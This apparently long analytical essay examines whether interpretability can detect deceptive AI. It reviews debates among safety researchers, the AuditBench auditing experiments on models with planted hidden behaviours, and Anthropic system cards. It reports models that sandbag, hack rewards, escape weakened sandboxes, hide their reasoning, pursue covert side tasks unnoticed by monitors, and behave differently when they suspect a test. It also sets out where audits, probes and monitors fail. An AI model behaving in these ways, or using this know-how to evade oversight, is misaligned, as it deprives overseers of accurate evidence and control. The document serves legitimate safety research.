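Hubinger reports that Olah, unlike many safety researchers, thought very strong interpretability was possible. Olah imagined a procedure that would turn a network back into readable code, which might be huge, as long as the Linux kernel, but would be faithful to the network. *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021), Christiano's reply to Olah's text, gives the most direct account of how this would expose deception. Christiano wrote that with a reasonably complete explanation of how a network was thinking, people could see if it was behaving well only because they were watching.

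But a deceptive model may not be thinking about deception during an audit. Segerie quotes Hubinger's argument about a factory-cleaning robot, which has no plan for what to do in a jungle because it has never been in one. Similarly, a model that has never had an opportunity to seize power may have no plan for doing so. It might only have learned that cooperating with an overseer is a good general strategy, and it could start planning once no overseer was present.

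This is a serious problem for methods that examine activations, such as linear probes and sparse autoencoders, because activations depend on the input. An auditor would have to find an input that brings out the plan, which is the same difficulty that behavioural testing faces. The weights, however, determine how the model responds to every input, including those nobody has tried. If a model would turn on its overseers in some situation, something in its weights must make it do so. Hubinger's argument therefore doesn't refute the premise for the method Olah wanted, which reads algorithms from weights, but that method is the hardest to apply to a large model.

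Segerie also objects that danger may not belong to any single part of a model. A feature for guns may mean only that the model can recognise one. A model's awareness of its own situation could likewise consist of harmless pieces, such as knowing the date and what its users need. Some of the relevant information may also be outside the network. For example, if a model looks up a recipe and follows it, its weights contain the habit of following recipes but not the recipe itself.

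Because of this, Segerie considers it hopeless to list a model's features and check each for danger, and he thinks Olah's plan to check circuits is the same idea in other words. He is right about lists of features, but a circuit contains more information because it specifies how features are connected. For example, it would be alarming to find a circuit in which "the overseer is watching" strongly promotes "follow the instructions", even though both features are harmless. The remaining problem is that the connection might run through thousands of neurons, as Segerie would expect of a complex behaviour.

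A more theoretical objection comes from cryptography. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts that probably no efficient method can distinguish deception from harmless randomness in every possible network. Someone could, in principle, hide a trigger in the weights as securely as a cipher hides a message. But it argues that networks produced by training contain only algorithms that training can learn, and these are unlikely to look like strong encryption. This answers the worry about deception that develops by accident, but is less reassuring about a backdoor that a skilled person plants on purpose.

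### How far people could get, and how soon

Olah expected networks to become easier to interpret as they improved. In the graph that Hubinger describes, very simple models are easy to understand, and somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need. Concepts then get clearer as models get stronger, until at about human level they become alien, though still clear. Olah gave the example of InceptionV1, which is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older image network. Zimmermann and colleagues later found no such improvement in newer image networks.

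In 2021, Olah considered scale the main weakness of the circuits approach. The largest circuit anyone had reverse engineered, the one for curves, had about 50,000 parameters. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had about 3.5 million times as many.

Christiano thought researchers should mostly not worry about this yet. He saw the real obstacle as people hardly ever understanding even a small piece of a network well. If they learned to, AI systems could probably repeat the steps easily on the largest models. He proposed a demanding test of understanding, replacing part of a network with an algorithm written by a person and checking whether the network worked as well as before. Olah's team had tried this with the curve detectors. Switching them off reduced the network's accuracy by 3.3%, and replacing them with the handwritten version recovered half of the loss. Christiano warned that the sample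 was small and that even a crude approximation might recover half, and he wanted somebody to finish the work.

Two years later Segerie saw little progress towards detecting deception. He cited a scale of eight levels of interpretability and thought that the field had reached the second level from the bottom. According to Hubinger, only the top two levels would help against deceptive models. In a well-known study of GPT-2 Small, researchers had explained why the model completes a certain kind of sentence with "Mary" instead of "John", but not why it considers either name at all. Segerie estimated that explaining their diagram and method would take a three-hour video.

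Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on Segerie's post that this was "very much the wrong type of reasoning to do about novel scientific research". He argued that breakthroughs make things possible that are hard to imagine beforehand. Later events support both of them. Nine months after the post, Anthropic published a dictionary of millions of features for a commercial model, which few people would have predicted. Ten months after that, DeepMind made research on such dictionaries a lower priority because simpler methods had beaten them.

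Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, don't think that more time would help. They argue that years of effort have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because the field started from the flawed assumption that people can understand something as complex as a large model by breaking it down into small mechanisms. The claim of failure is too strong. Two months earlier, Anthropic had discovered that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes, which is a small insight into behaviour. The sceptics have a much better case for doubting that such insights can add up to an audit.

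Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) argues that complexity need not prevent understanding. Biologists have learned a lot about living things by studying them at several levels, even with imperfect measurements, while interpretability researchers can record everything in a network and repeat an experiment as often as they like. The company guessed that fewer than 150 people were working on interpretability full-time, so there should be a lot left to discover. Goodfire sells this kind of research, but the argument is reasonable. It is more convincing as a reason to fund the field than as a forecast, since researchers have had complete access to networks from the beginning.

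Stephen Casper complained that nobody could tell whether interpretability tools were any good. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), he wrote that interpretability had a role in almost every plan for safe AI, yet engineers had few tools that helped with real problems. He asked researchers to judge their methods by practical usefulness. In an interview with Filan (2023), he discussed a benchmark for this, which tests whether interpretability tools help people find Trojans, hidden faults deliberately planted in a network. Because the experimenters know which Trojans were planted, they can check whether a tool helped.

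One defence of the existing research is that basic science often has no use at first, but researchers still need a way to recognise progress. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark, scores methods on how precisely they locate a specific concept or the mechanism behind a task, and on whether experiments confirm the result. Casper's approach is closer to a safety audit, because a method could locate a named mechanism very well and still never find a fault that nobody suspects.

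### The goal for 2027

Amodei set out the most ambitious timetable in his 2025 essay. He wanted an "MRI for AI", a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit. He said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability could reach this point within five to ten years, or by 2030 to 2035. But he also thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. On these estimates, the MRI would probably arrive years after the systems for which it is most needed.

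Amodei calls this a race, and two of his proposals would give interpretability more resources or time. He asks other companies and academics to do more research, and he supports controls on AI chip exports to China. If the controls put democracies one or two years ahead, those countries could spend some of that time on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. Anthropic also has a goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

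It is hard to say how close Anthropic is to this goal, because the wording doesn't specify how reliable the detection must be or which problems count. Nobody can confirm that a tool finds most of a model's problems without knowing what those problems are. In November 2026, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere were still investigating whether neurons or learned directions are the right units to study. Developers can sometimes detect a problem without settling that question. DeepMind's probe for harmful requests was very accurate, for example, but its designers knew what they were looking for. If the goal includes problems that nobody has thought of, Anthropic seems unlikely to reach it in 2027.

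Nanda doubts that interpretability will ever be highly reliable, at least if people do the research, though he says he is not very confident about this. The tools miss things, and researchers have no independent account of a network's workings to check the results against. Models also seem to have a long tail of half-learned habits and special cases besides their cleaner mechanisms. Above all, it is hard to prove that something is absent. An auditor would learn a lot from finding a circuit for deception, but may miss one that is there. Nanda asks whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough, or whether 99.99% would be necessary.

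### What a clean audit is worth

An invented example shows how much an imperfect audit could help. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden problem, that the audit detects 80% of these problems, and that it raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models. For 1,000 models, the results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden problem | 80 | 20 |
| No hidden problem | 45 | 855 |

Of the 875 models that pass, 20 (about 2.3%) have a hidden problem. The audit has cut the risk to less than a quarter of what it was, so it is well worth doing. But a model that passes isn't certain to be safe, and a 2.3% risk is high if the hidden problem could cause a catastrophe. To bring the risk below 0.1%, the audit would have to detect more than 99% of the problems. An alarm doesn't prove that a model has a problem either, since 45 of the 125 flagged models are sound.

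If a second audit were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, passing both would reduce the risk to about 0.5%. If it missed the same 20 models as the first, it would add nothing. Even an unreliable check is therefore valuable if it fails in different cases from the others, which is why Nanda recommends combining interpretability with behavioural tests.

The 80% figure is the weakest part of any such calculation. Estimating it means running the audit on models with known problems. In practice, someone has planted those problems, and they may be easier to detect than problems that arise on their own.

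### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In late 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published "A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability", which proposed that the field move away from complete reverse engineering and measure its progress by results on tasks relevant to safety. This revises the premise that people can learn to read a network in time. On the new view, they can learn enough in time to help somewhat, and they should keep checking that they are helping.

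The revised premise is much easier to believe. Under it, a linear probe that catches harmful requests counts as a success even though it explains very little about the model, and nobody has to understand 99.99% of a network. But it gives up part of what made the original plan attractive. Reverse engineering was supposed to expose problems nobody had imagined, while a task with a measurable result usually starts from a problem somebody already has in mind. Planted faults are a partial exception, since whoever plants them can keep them secret from the auditors.

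*The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticises this approach from the other side. The post argues that studying a model's internals takes extra effort, but the results have to compete with methods that avoid that effort. The research that survives will therefore be whatever beats those methods, whether or not it has produced any understanding. The post's example is a technique that translates activations into sentences. Users can't trace which part of an activation led to a sentence, and the translator may invent thoughts that the model never had, so the technique is poor both as science and as a way to monitor models.

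This could well happen, especially if researchers choose tasks that are too short or too easy. Still, DeepMind's team learned how weak its sparse autoencoders were at finding harmful requests only by comparing them with a simpler method. Researchers who had judged the autoencoders by how much understanding they seemed to provide had been far more optimistic.

### Acting on a warning

The last premise is that people will act on evidence of danger. In 2023, Anthropic planned to use such evidence to warn others that a model shouldn't be deployed. If alignment proved practically impossible, the company would "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could try to prevent the development of dangerous AI. Christiano thought the simplest benefit of interpretability was a much clearer warning of this kind, but added that it "may or may not be enough" to make people fix the problem.

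Amodei expects that conclusive evidence of a dangerous model, if anyone ever finds it, will most likely come from interpretability. His company has bet the most on such warnings, yet he doubted that even companies in democratic countries would slow down in response to risk. He compared opposing the market to stopping a freight train with a toe, and thought a slowdown would be "just barely possible" if the evidence were truly compelling.

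An easier way for a developer to respond to an alarm is to train the model until the alarm stops. Christiano warned that if developers penalise a model for appearing to think certain thoughts, the model will be trained to hide them. In the invented example, if this reduced the detection rate from 80% to 20%, the risk after a clean audit would be 8.6%, barely below the original 10%. Amodei therefore compares interpretability to an exam whose questions the model must not see during training. He advises developers not to train production models directly on what the tools show, and not to consult the tools too often when adjusting the training, because each use reveals a little about the exam to the model.

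This advice is sound, but it rules out one of the four uses on Olah's 2019 list. Developers can't safely use the same tools both to audit a model and to give it feedback on its reasoning. Hubinger had mentioned the risk that such feedback would produce a model that only looks transparent.

Segerie fears that interpretability will change developers' behaviour for the worse. He once spent a few hours studying the mechanism of induction heads and came away with a strong feeling of understanding, which he later decided was false. A company might feel similarly reassured, or use its interpretability research to make risky development look respectable. He also objects to the idea behind the strategy, that people must first build dangerous systems and then inspect them. He would rather slow down AI development and avoid building such systems.

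Interpretability could also speed up the development of more capable AI. Segerie says that understanding induction heads has already led to better model designs, and that researchers have made models run faster with a method very similar to one that reads a model's predictions from its middle layers. He expects companies to find such uses more easily than safety uses, because they can measure speed but have no clear measure of safety.

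According to Hubinger, Olah agreed that interpretability probably speeds up AI to some extent. Olah thought the main question was whether people who understand networks can design better ones than an automated search can. If so, AI will advance faster, but developers will also have a strong reason to understand what they build. If not, interpretability won't speed things up much, and it will still be useful for auditing. He therefore expected any harm to come with a larger benefit. But a company could use a single trick from a paper to make its models faster and ignore the rest, which would add to the harm without the benefit.

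This premise has the least evidence of the four. It will hold only if companies have decided in advance what they will do after a bad result, which research on neurons cannot settle.

### Other reasons for the rise

The argument is too disputed to explain on its own why interpretability became so prominent. One further cause was a change in how researchers thought about misalignment. In 2019, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Hubinger and several co-authors, described how a network might acquire its own goal during training and pretend to share the developers' goal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had sorted problems in 2016 by what the designer supplies, but this failure could occur even if the designer had supplied the right objective. Researchers who took that possibility seriously had a strong reason to study the trained network itself.

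Interpretability soon appeared in many plans. *Transparency and AGI safety* reports that Hubinger later reviewed eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. Each needed either sufficient interpretability or "myopia" (not pursuing long-term results) to ensure that the trained system kept to its intended objective in new conditions. The post adds that with perfect transparency, developers could do more than audit a finished model. They could watch a system during training and stop it before it acquired a dangerous ability. The author admits that nobody is close to this in practice.

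Anthropic's founding gave interpretability researchers a well-funded place to work. Amodei writes that he and the other founders made interpretability "a central part of the new company's direction" and turned it towards language models. It was always one part of a broader strategy. Anthropic's 2023 statement lists it as one of six areas of safety research and describes it as the best hope for moderately difficult scenarios. The company thought that scalable oversight, one of the five problems of 2016, might be the most promising approach to training systems beyond human ability.

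Outside the companies, Open Philanthropy supported the field. It published Olah's request for proposals in 2021 and later recommended a grant of $737,000 over two years for a group led by Atticus Geiger to do research, produce course materials and run a mentoring programme. By 2025, Open Philanthropy's guide for applicants covered 21 areas of technical safety research, so interpretability researchers were competing for money with researchers working on many other topics.

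Interpretability also attracted new researchers. Segerie reports that at the end of one training course in June 2023, 14 of the 16 projects were on interpretability, and that hackathons on it drew about three times as many people as those on other safety topics. He admits that he took it up himself because it suited his mathematical background, without asking many questions. Olah had encouraged such interest. In 2019 he pointed out that interpretability needs less computing power than training large models, so people outside the big laboratories could contribute, and he hoped to recruit neuroscientists. He had also founded *Distill*, an academic journal that gave researchers credit for visualizations and clear explanations. The subject's appeal to researchers helps explain why the field grew faster than the evidence for the four premises, though it doesn't make them more likely to be true.

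Finally, opaque models became products that huge numbers of people use. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users and encourage impulsive decisions. Goodfire notes that before the release, OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was "off", but that the company recognised the problem only when users reported it. Better tools might have helped the testers diagnose the problem. Companies also have commercial reasons to want such tools. Amodei gives the example of mortgage decisions, where the law requires an explanation that current models can't provide.

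The theory of deceptive models is probably the best explanation for why interpretability became part of alignment strategy, and Anthropic's support explains much of its scale. Olah was already studying circuits in 2018, so neither started the research. ChatGPT came later still and mostly gave people outside the field a reason to care.

Amodei and Olah, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems" with Christiano, went to Anthropic together. Christiano ran OpenAI's language model alignment team and then moved to the Alignment Research Center (Filan, 2021). He wrote in 2021 that he had become significantly more optimistic about mechanistic interpretability over the previous four years, and he gave Olah much of the credit for championing it. He still expected many neurons to be "complicated messes" that a person could understand only one aspect at a time.

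"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", the 2021 list that Steinhardt and Schulman co-wrote, did not give interpretability its own heading either, though it fits naturally under "Monitoring". Even then, a broad list of safety problems could treat interpretability as a means to something else. Steinhardt later worked on the January 2026 study that traced circuits through single neurons. Hendrycks, the list's first author, became one of interpretability's best-known critics.

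## Interpretability in safety audits of language models

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the auditing game as an experiment on a language model. They took a model that hacked its reward and trained it to conceal that objective, and four teams of people who didn't know the objective searched for it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams succeeded. People can therefore uncover a goal that a model has learned to hide, but four attempts on one model are too few to estimate reliably how often they would succeed.

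A second game that year went worse for the auditors. Jordan Taylor and colleagues used models that sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. The auditors could not identify these models with access to their outputs alone. This is a reason for examining models' internals, provided that the tools for doing so succeed where prompting fails.

Auditing games with human players produce few results, because skilled auditors are scarce and a team can't replay a game once it has heard the answer. Trenton Bricken and colleagues instead had AI agents audit the model that Marks and colleagues had trained. Sheshadri and colleagues then built 56 models for such agents to audit, to compare tools that look inside a model with tools that only prompt it. Nearly all of Sheshadri's team worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and one member, Ewart, had co-written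 one of the 2023 papers that introduced sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for language models, so the team had no obvious reason to present interpretability unfavourably.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Each model in AuditBench is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering every user, are easy to notice, but others appear only in certain conversations. For example, one model slightly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally.

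Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown it. The resulting models often disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. Half of the models were trained only to imitate replies that didn't reveal it. The other half were also penalised for disclosing it, through a training method called KTO, and revealed it less often.

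The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to name ten candidate behaviours, and a run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. Each tool had 896 runs, 16 on each model. This standard is lenient, because a developer deciding whether to release a model would receive ten candidates, most or all of them false, and would not know which, if any, were right.

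### Tools that read or change activations

One of the internal tools was a steering vector, which is the average difference between a model's activations in two contrasting situations, such as giving honest and dishonest answers:

v = average(h_honest) − average(h_dishonest)

Adding a multiple of v to the residual stream while the model is writing pushes it towards honesty, and subtracting it pushes the other way:

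h′ = h + αv

Suppose two entries of the stream average (0.9, 0.4) over honest answers and (0.1, 0.4) over dishonest ones. Then v is the difference, (0.8, 0). Adding αv to the activations (0.2, 0.7) gives (1.0, 0.7) when α = 1 and (−0.6, 0.7) when α = −1. If every honest example also happened to contain an apology, v would represent apologising as well as honesty, and nothing in the calculation would show this. Sheshadri and colleagues tried one vector made from honest and dishonest answers and another made from openings that lead a model to confess.

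The logit lens applies the model's final step to the residual stream at a middle layer, which gives a score for every possible next token before the model has finished computing. Sheshadri and colleagues kept only the places where this early prediction differed a lot from the final one. The J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap applied to neurons, serves a similar purpose.

An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions, in sentences, about another model's activations. Sheshadri and colleagues asked it about each token five times. Repetition guards against random mistakes, but not against mistakes the oracle makes every time it encounters a certain pattern.

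For the SAE, they recorded the 50 most active features at each token. This produced far too much for the auditor to read, so another language model discarded every token whose features had no common theme. This filter was a sensible way to reduce noise, but it may also have discarded the strange combinations of features that a hidden behaviour could depend on.

### Better prompts beat internal tools

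One behavioural tool is prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. Another, user sampling, has the model write the user's next message instead of its own, and a third, text completion, drops the chat format. A model trained to be discreet as an assistant may be less discreet when it writes as the user or completes plain text. In the "scaffolded" version of each tool, a second model writes a varied set of prompts and collects the answers.

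| Auditor's extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools uses the model's internals. Without the second model to write prompts, they were no better than chat, so their advantage seems to have come from the variety of prompts.

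Internal tools helped with the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had not been penalized for confessing. The five tools averaged 46.9% on these models, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. Activation oracles and steering towards confession were the most useful, while SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model. On the models trained with KTO, the internal tools averaged three to four percentage points worse than chat.

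This is discouraging, because a model that has learned under pressure not to give itself away is closer to the case that worries safety researchers. But prompting didn't work reliably on such models either. The average success rate on KTO models that had learned from conversations was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Some successes are not visible in the averages. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific legislation, and the auditor found this in just one of 16 runs using chat alone. With an SAE, the auditor saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy and found the behaviour in eight runs. The SAE therefore suggested where to look, as its defenders claim it can. However, the auditor found the behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 runs each with scaffolded prefilling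 and text completion.

In almost every run, scaffolded user sampling exposed the model that praised Anthropic's researchers. It worked because the model, when it had to write the user's messages, invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped with this model.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the internal tools. The SAE, the logit lens and the oracle all examined activations from the same 50 general prompts, whereas the scaffolded tools generated new prompts and could take hints from the auditor about what to try. If none of the 50 prompts mentioned Anthropic, the activations would probably have shown little trace of the model's favouritism. Hubinger's factory robot example illustrated this weakness of activations. Pairing an SAE with a prompt generator would show how much of the gap comes from the prompts.

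The auditor itself caused some of the failure. One model cheated at programming tasks by writing in the expected test answers, and the SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The auditor saw this but asked general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering often made models confess to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time on those. Sheshadri and colleagues call this problem the "tool-to-agent gap" and think it may narrow as agents become more capable. It also affected behavioural tools. The auditor never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

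### Planted faults and natural ones

All of these models have faults planted through brief, narrow training. Julian Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that such training leaves clearly readable traces in a model's activations. An AI agent that compared the activations before and after training could infer the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that only prompted the model. Developers could realistically make the same comparison, because they have earlier versions of their own models. But a fault that developed gradually over months of varied training might not leave such a clear trace, so tests on planted faults may make interpretability tools look better than they are.

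*Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests how well explanations of a model predict its behaviour, makes the same point about auditing games in general. Their results can vary a great deal with how researchers trained the target, and it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with natural ones.

AuditBench also has no tool based on single neurons, since it appeared eight months before Cammarata's essay. If most neurons each do one job, an auditor could read them without training a dictionary or dealing with the errors it adds. But as Hindustan Times notes, it is too early to tell whether his approach will scale to the millions of neurons in a frontier model.

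### Models that suspect a test

The human teams in 2025 were looking for a hidden objective in a model built to have one. A developer preparing a release doesn't know whether there is one to find, and the model may recognise the tests. For example, a model might misbehave in 1% of conversations that it recognises as tests and in 5% of those that it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the developer will measure a rate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%, but the rate with real users will be 5%, almost three times as high. More tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

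Steering offers a way around this if researchers can find the direction that represents "this is a test". They can then measure how the model behaves with that representation suppressed. Anthropic tried this before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In the system card (the developer's report on a model's tests and risks), Anthropic says it "experimented with interpretability methods", including activation oracles and attribution graphs, as part of its alignment assessment.

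Suppressing Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested made some kinds of misbehaviour modestly more common, according to passages of its system card quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The model became more willing to follow harmful instructions from the company deploying it and to help with misuse, while most other results hardly changed. Ordinary tests had not shown this, so intervening on the model's internals added to the behavioural evidence.

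Anthropic offered two interpretations. Opus 4.6 may be more likely to help with misuse in real use than the tests suggested. Or treating a request as a possible test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would treat real requests the same way and the tests were accurate. Mowshowitz thought it shouldn't be hard to find out which is true. One could check whether the same internal representation is active during real attempts at misuse. If it is, Anthropic's experiment removed a safeguard that would have worked in real use.

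In this experiment, Anthropic may also have underestimated the effect of removing the model's suspicion that it was being tested. Mowshowitz reports that steering made the model mention its suspicions less often but had little effect on suspicions it didn't put into words, so the model may have gone on suspecting a test in many of the conversations.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described the company's most capable model up to then. Anthropic had trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the card, lists some of the SAE's features, including "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The company used gradients to estimate which features influenced the model's behaviour.

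Anthropic also used the SAE during training. *Section 4b*, a summary of the card's alignment chapter, explains that an automated system chose features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception, distress and awareness of being tested, and regularly checked samples of the training transcripts for them. This is an efficient use of a dictionary, because nobody has to read millions of features and an alarm only has to identify a transcript that deserves a closer look. But the system looks only for concepts that people already had in mind, so it gives up much of the SAE's advantage over a linear probe. Anthropic repeated the procedure on Claude Opus 4.7 later the same month.

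Anthropic searched Claude Mythos's activations for the thought "this is a test", where it had previously relied on the model to write it. It then suppressed the thought to see whether the model's behaviour changed. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes this search as one of the most innovative parts of the work. Failure-First's *Mythos system card analysis* reports that the activations showed awareness of being tested in 7.6% of the turns in Anthropic's audits, and that nobody could have detected this from the text.

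That figure is hard to check because, by definition, the awareness it measures does not appear in the model's output. A feature labelled "awareness of being tested" might also respond to stories about exams, which would make 7.6% too high. Or it might miss a kind of suspicion that has its own feature, which would make the figure too low. Suppressing the feature is a partial check, since a change in behaviour would show that the feature has an effect, but not that its label is accurate. Anthropic also ran the experiments itself, on a model whose weights outsiders do not have.

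### Fewer escapes and more suspicion

The problem had become more pressing by November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Before the release, Anthropic put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and gave it more than 1,800 tasks, most of which it could complete only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often it and earlier models used files or credentials from outside:

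| Model | Tasks in which it went outside |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% may overstate the progress. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and an impossible task inside a weak sandbox is probably fairly easy to recognise as a test. Anthropic acknowledged that these suspicions make the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

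Suspicion of being tested can't easily explain the whole improvement, since Opus 5.5 did almost as well and its outputs expressed less of it. But Opus 5.5 may have suspected a test without stating it in its outputs. Rerunning the tasks with the internal representation of "this is a test" suppressed would check this directly. If Mythos 5.2 still escaped in about 3% of tasks, the improvement would be much more convincing.

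Help Net Security lists interpretability research among the evidence Anthropic draws on, along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model before its release. Outside testers are valuable because they have less reason than the developer to read an ambiguous result favourably. But if they can only prompt the model, they will have the same trouble as the developer has in its own behavioural tests when the model suspects it is being tested.

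### When the written reasoning is incomplete

Segerie objected to interpretability because overseers could read a model's chain of thought instead. That was a strong argument in 2023, but it depends on the model writing down the reasoning it uses. In *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (TIME, November 2026), Booth reports that models that suspect someone is watching can be selective about what they write, and can increasingly reason without writing it down. He compares the chain of thought to a maths student's scrap paper.

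Failure-First reports that, by one measure in Anthropic's cards, the rate of discrepancies in the model's written reasoning rose from 5% for Opus 4.6 to 65% for Mythos Preview. The two models were released to testers or customers two months apart. A single measure can exaggerate, and this one doesn't show that two-thirds of everything the model writes about its reasoning is false. Even so, an overseer could not rely on the written reasoning alone after such a result.

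The SHADE-Arena test measures how often a model can carry out a secret task alongside its official one without a monitor noticing. *Section 4b* puts Mythos Preview's success rate at about 4–5% under realistic conditions, the highest of any model tested. The rate was 13.8% when the model had a hidden scratchpad to reason on. Reasoning that happens entirely in a model's activations is similarly hidden, but someone with the right tools might still read it.

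As models' chains of thought become less informative, evidence from their internals becomes more valuable but no more reliable. An activation oracle that was too error-prone to be worth consulting alongside an informative chain of thought may be worth consulting without one, but auditors will have less text to check its answers against.

### Probes in everyday use

Internal evidence already influences what some deployed models do, through linear probes and similar small classifiers, the simplest tools available. In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind independently published ways to make these classifiers practical for catching misuse of commercial models, such as a jailbroken request for help with a weapon. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* explains that a separate language model can check every conversation for misuse, but may double the cost of running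 the service if it is about as capable as the model it monitors. A probe adds almost nothing to the cost because it uses activations the model has already computed. Combining the two reduced both the cost and the number of errors.

Booth says that Anthropic uses such probes to flag problems before an answer reaches the user. In these cases, the model's internal representations determine whether the user receives an answer, a more direct effect than most interpretability research has had. But these probes, like DeepMind's earlier one for harmful requests, can detect only what their designers thought to look for.

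Goodfire has gone further by using probes in training. In a study published in November 2026, its researchers gave models maths puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open the file. Under ordinary training, which rewarded only correct solutions, the models learned to open it almost every time. The researchers then penalised a model whenever a probe detected reward hacking in its activations. Goodfire says the technique sharply reduced cheating and could also make models less likely to tell users what they want to hear.

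Christiano and Amodei had warned against this kind of training, which may only teach a model to avoid setting off the probe. With the maths puzzles, researchers can rule this out by checking whether the model opened the file. Developers would most want to use the technique on hidden long-term goals, where there is no file to check. A cautious developer could train with one probe and keep a different kind of tool for the audit, but both might miss the same problems.

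Goodfire had tested the technique only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest ones. Booth quotes Thomas Fel, one of the researchers, as saying he expects internal concepts to be cleaner in larger models. Olah expected something similar in 2019, but it did not hold among image networks.

### What has changed a decision

Interpretability is central to a safety plan only if its results influence what a developer does with a model. Anthropic had reason to trust its misuse tests less after suppressing test awareness in Opus 4.6, but it still released the model. In April 2026, the company made the most drastic decision of the period and withheld Mythos Preview from the public. According to Failure-First, it did so because the model could carry out cyberattacks, an ability Anthropic could measure by giving it hacking tasks. The company also said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which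 governs its releases, had not required the decision.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the estimate at "low" and referred readers to the company's August risk report for the reasoning.

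Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out that reasoning as eight claims. They include that models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can conceal, that the harm to be expected from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment which is both unknown and present in most situations is very unlikely. None of the eight is a claim about interpretability. The natural place for it is under the claim about unknown misalignment, which has four supporting arguments:

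- Anthropic's experience with its earlier models
- its experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment
- the particular training processes behind the current models
- the results of the alignment assessment

The alignment assessment of Opus 4.6 included interpretability work along with tests of sabotage, reward hacking and much else. If the risk report also treats it as part of that assessment, the interpretability work is one component of one of four arguments for one of eight claims. Removing it would weaken the case somewhat but leave the other arguments in place. A plan that treated interpretability as necessary would specify in advance a finding about a model's internals that would stop a release, or a check of the internals that every model had to pass.

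Anthropic could have good reasons not to write such a rule yet. On AuditBench's harder models, the internal tools did worse than chatting with the model, and requiring a check that performs this badly would mostly produce false confidence. But the risk report lists among its argument's limitations that models may be aware of being tested more often than Anthropic believes. Such awareness could undermine the rest of the company's evidence, and behavioural tests are poorly suited to measuring it, so this is where Anthropic depends most on its internal tools.
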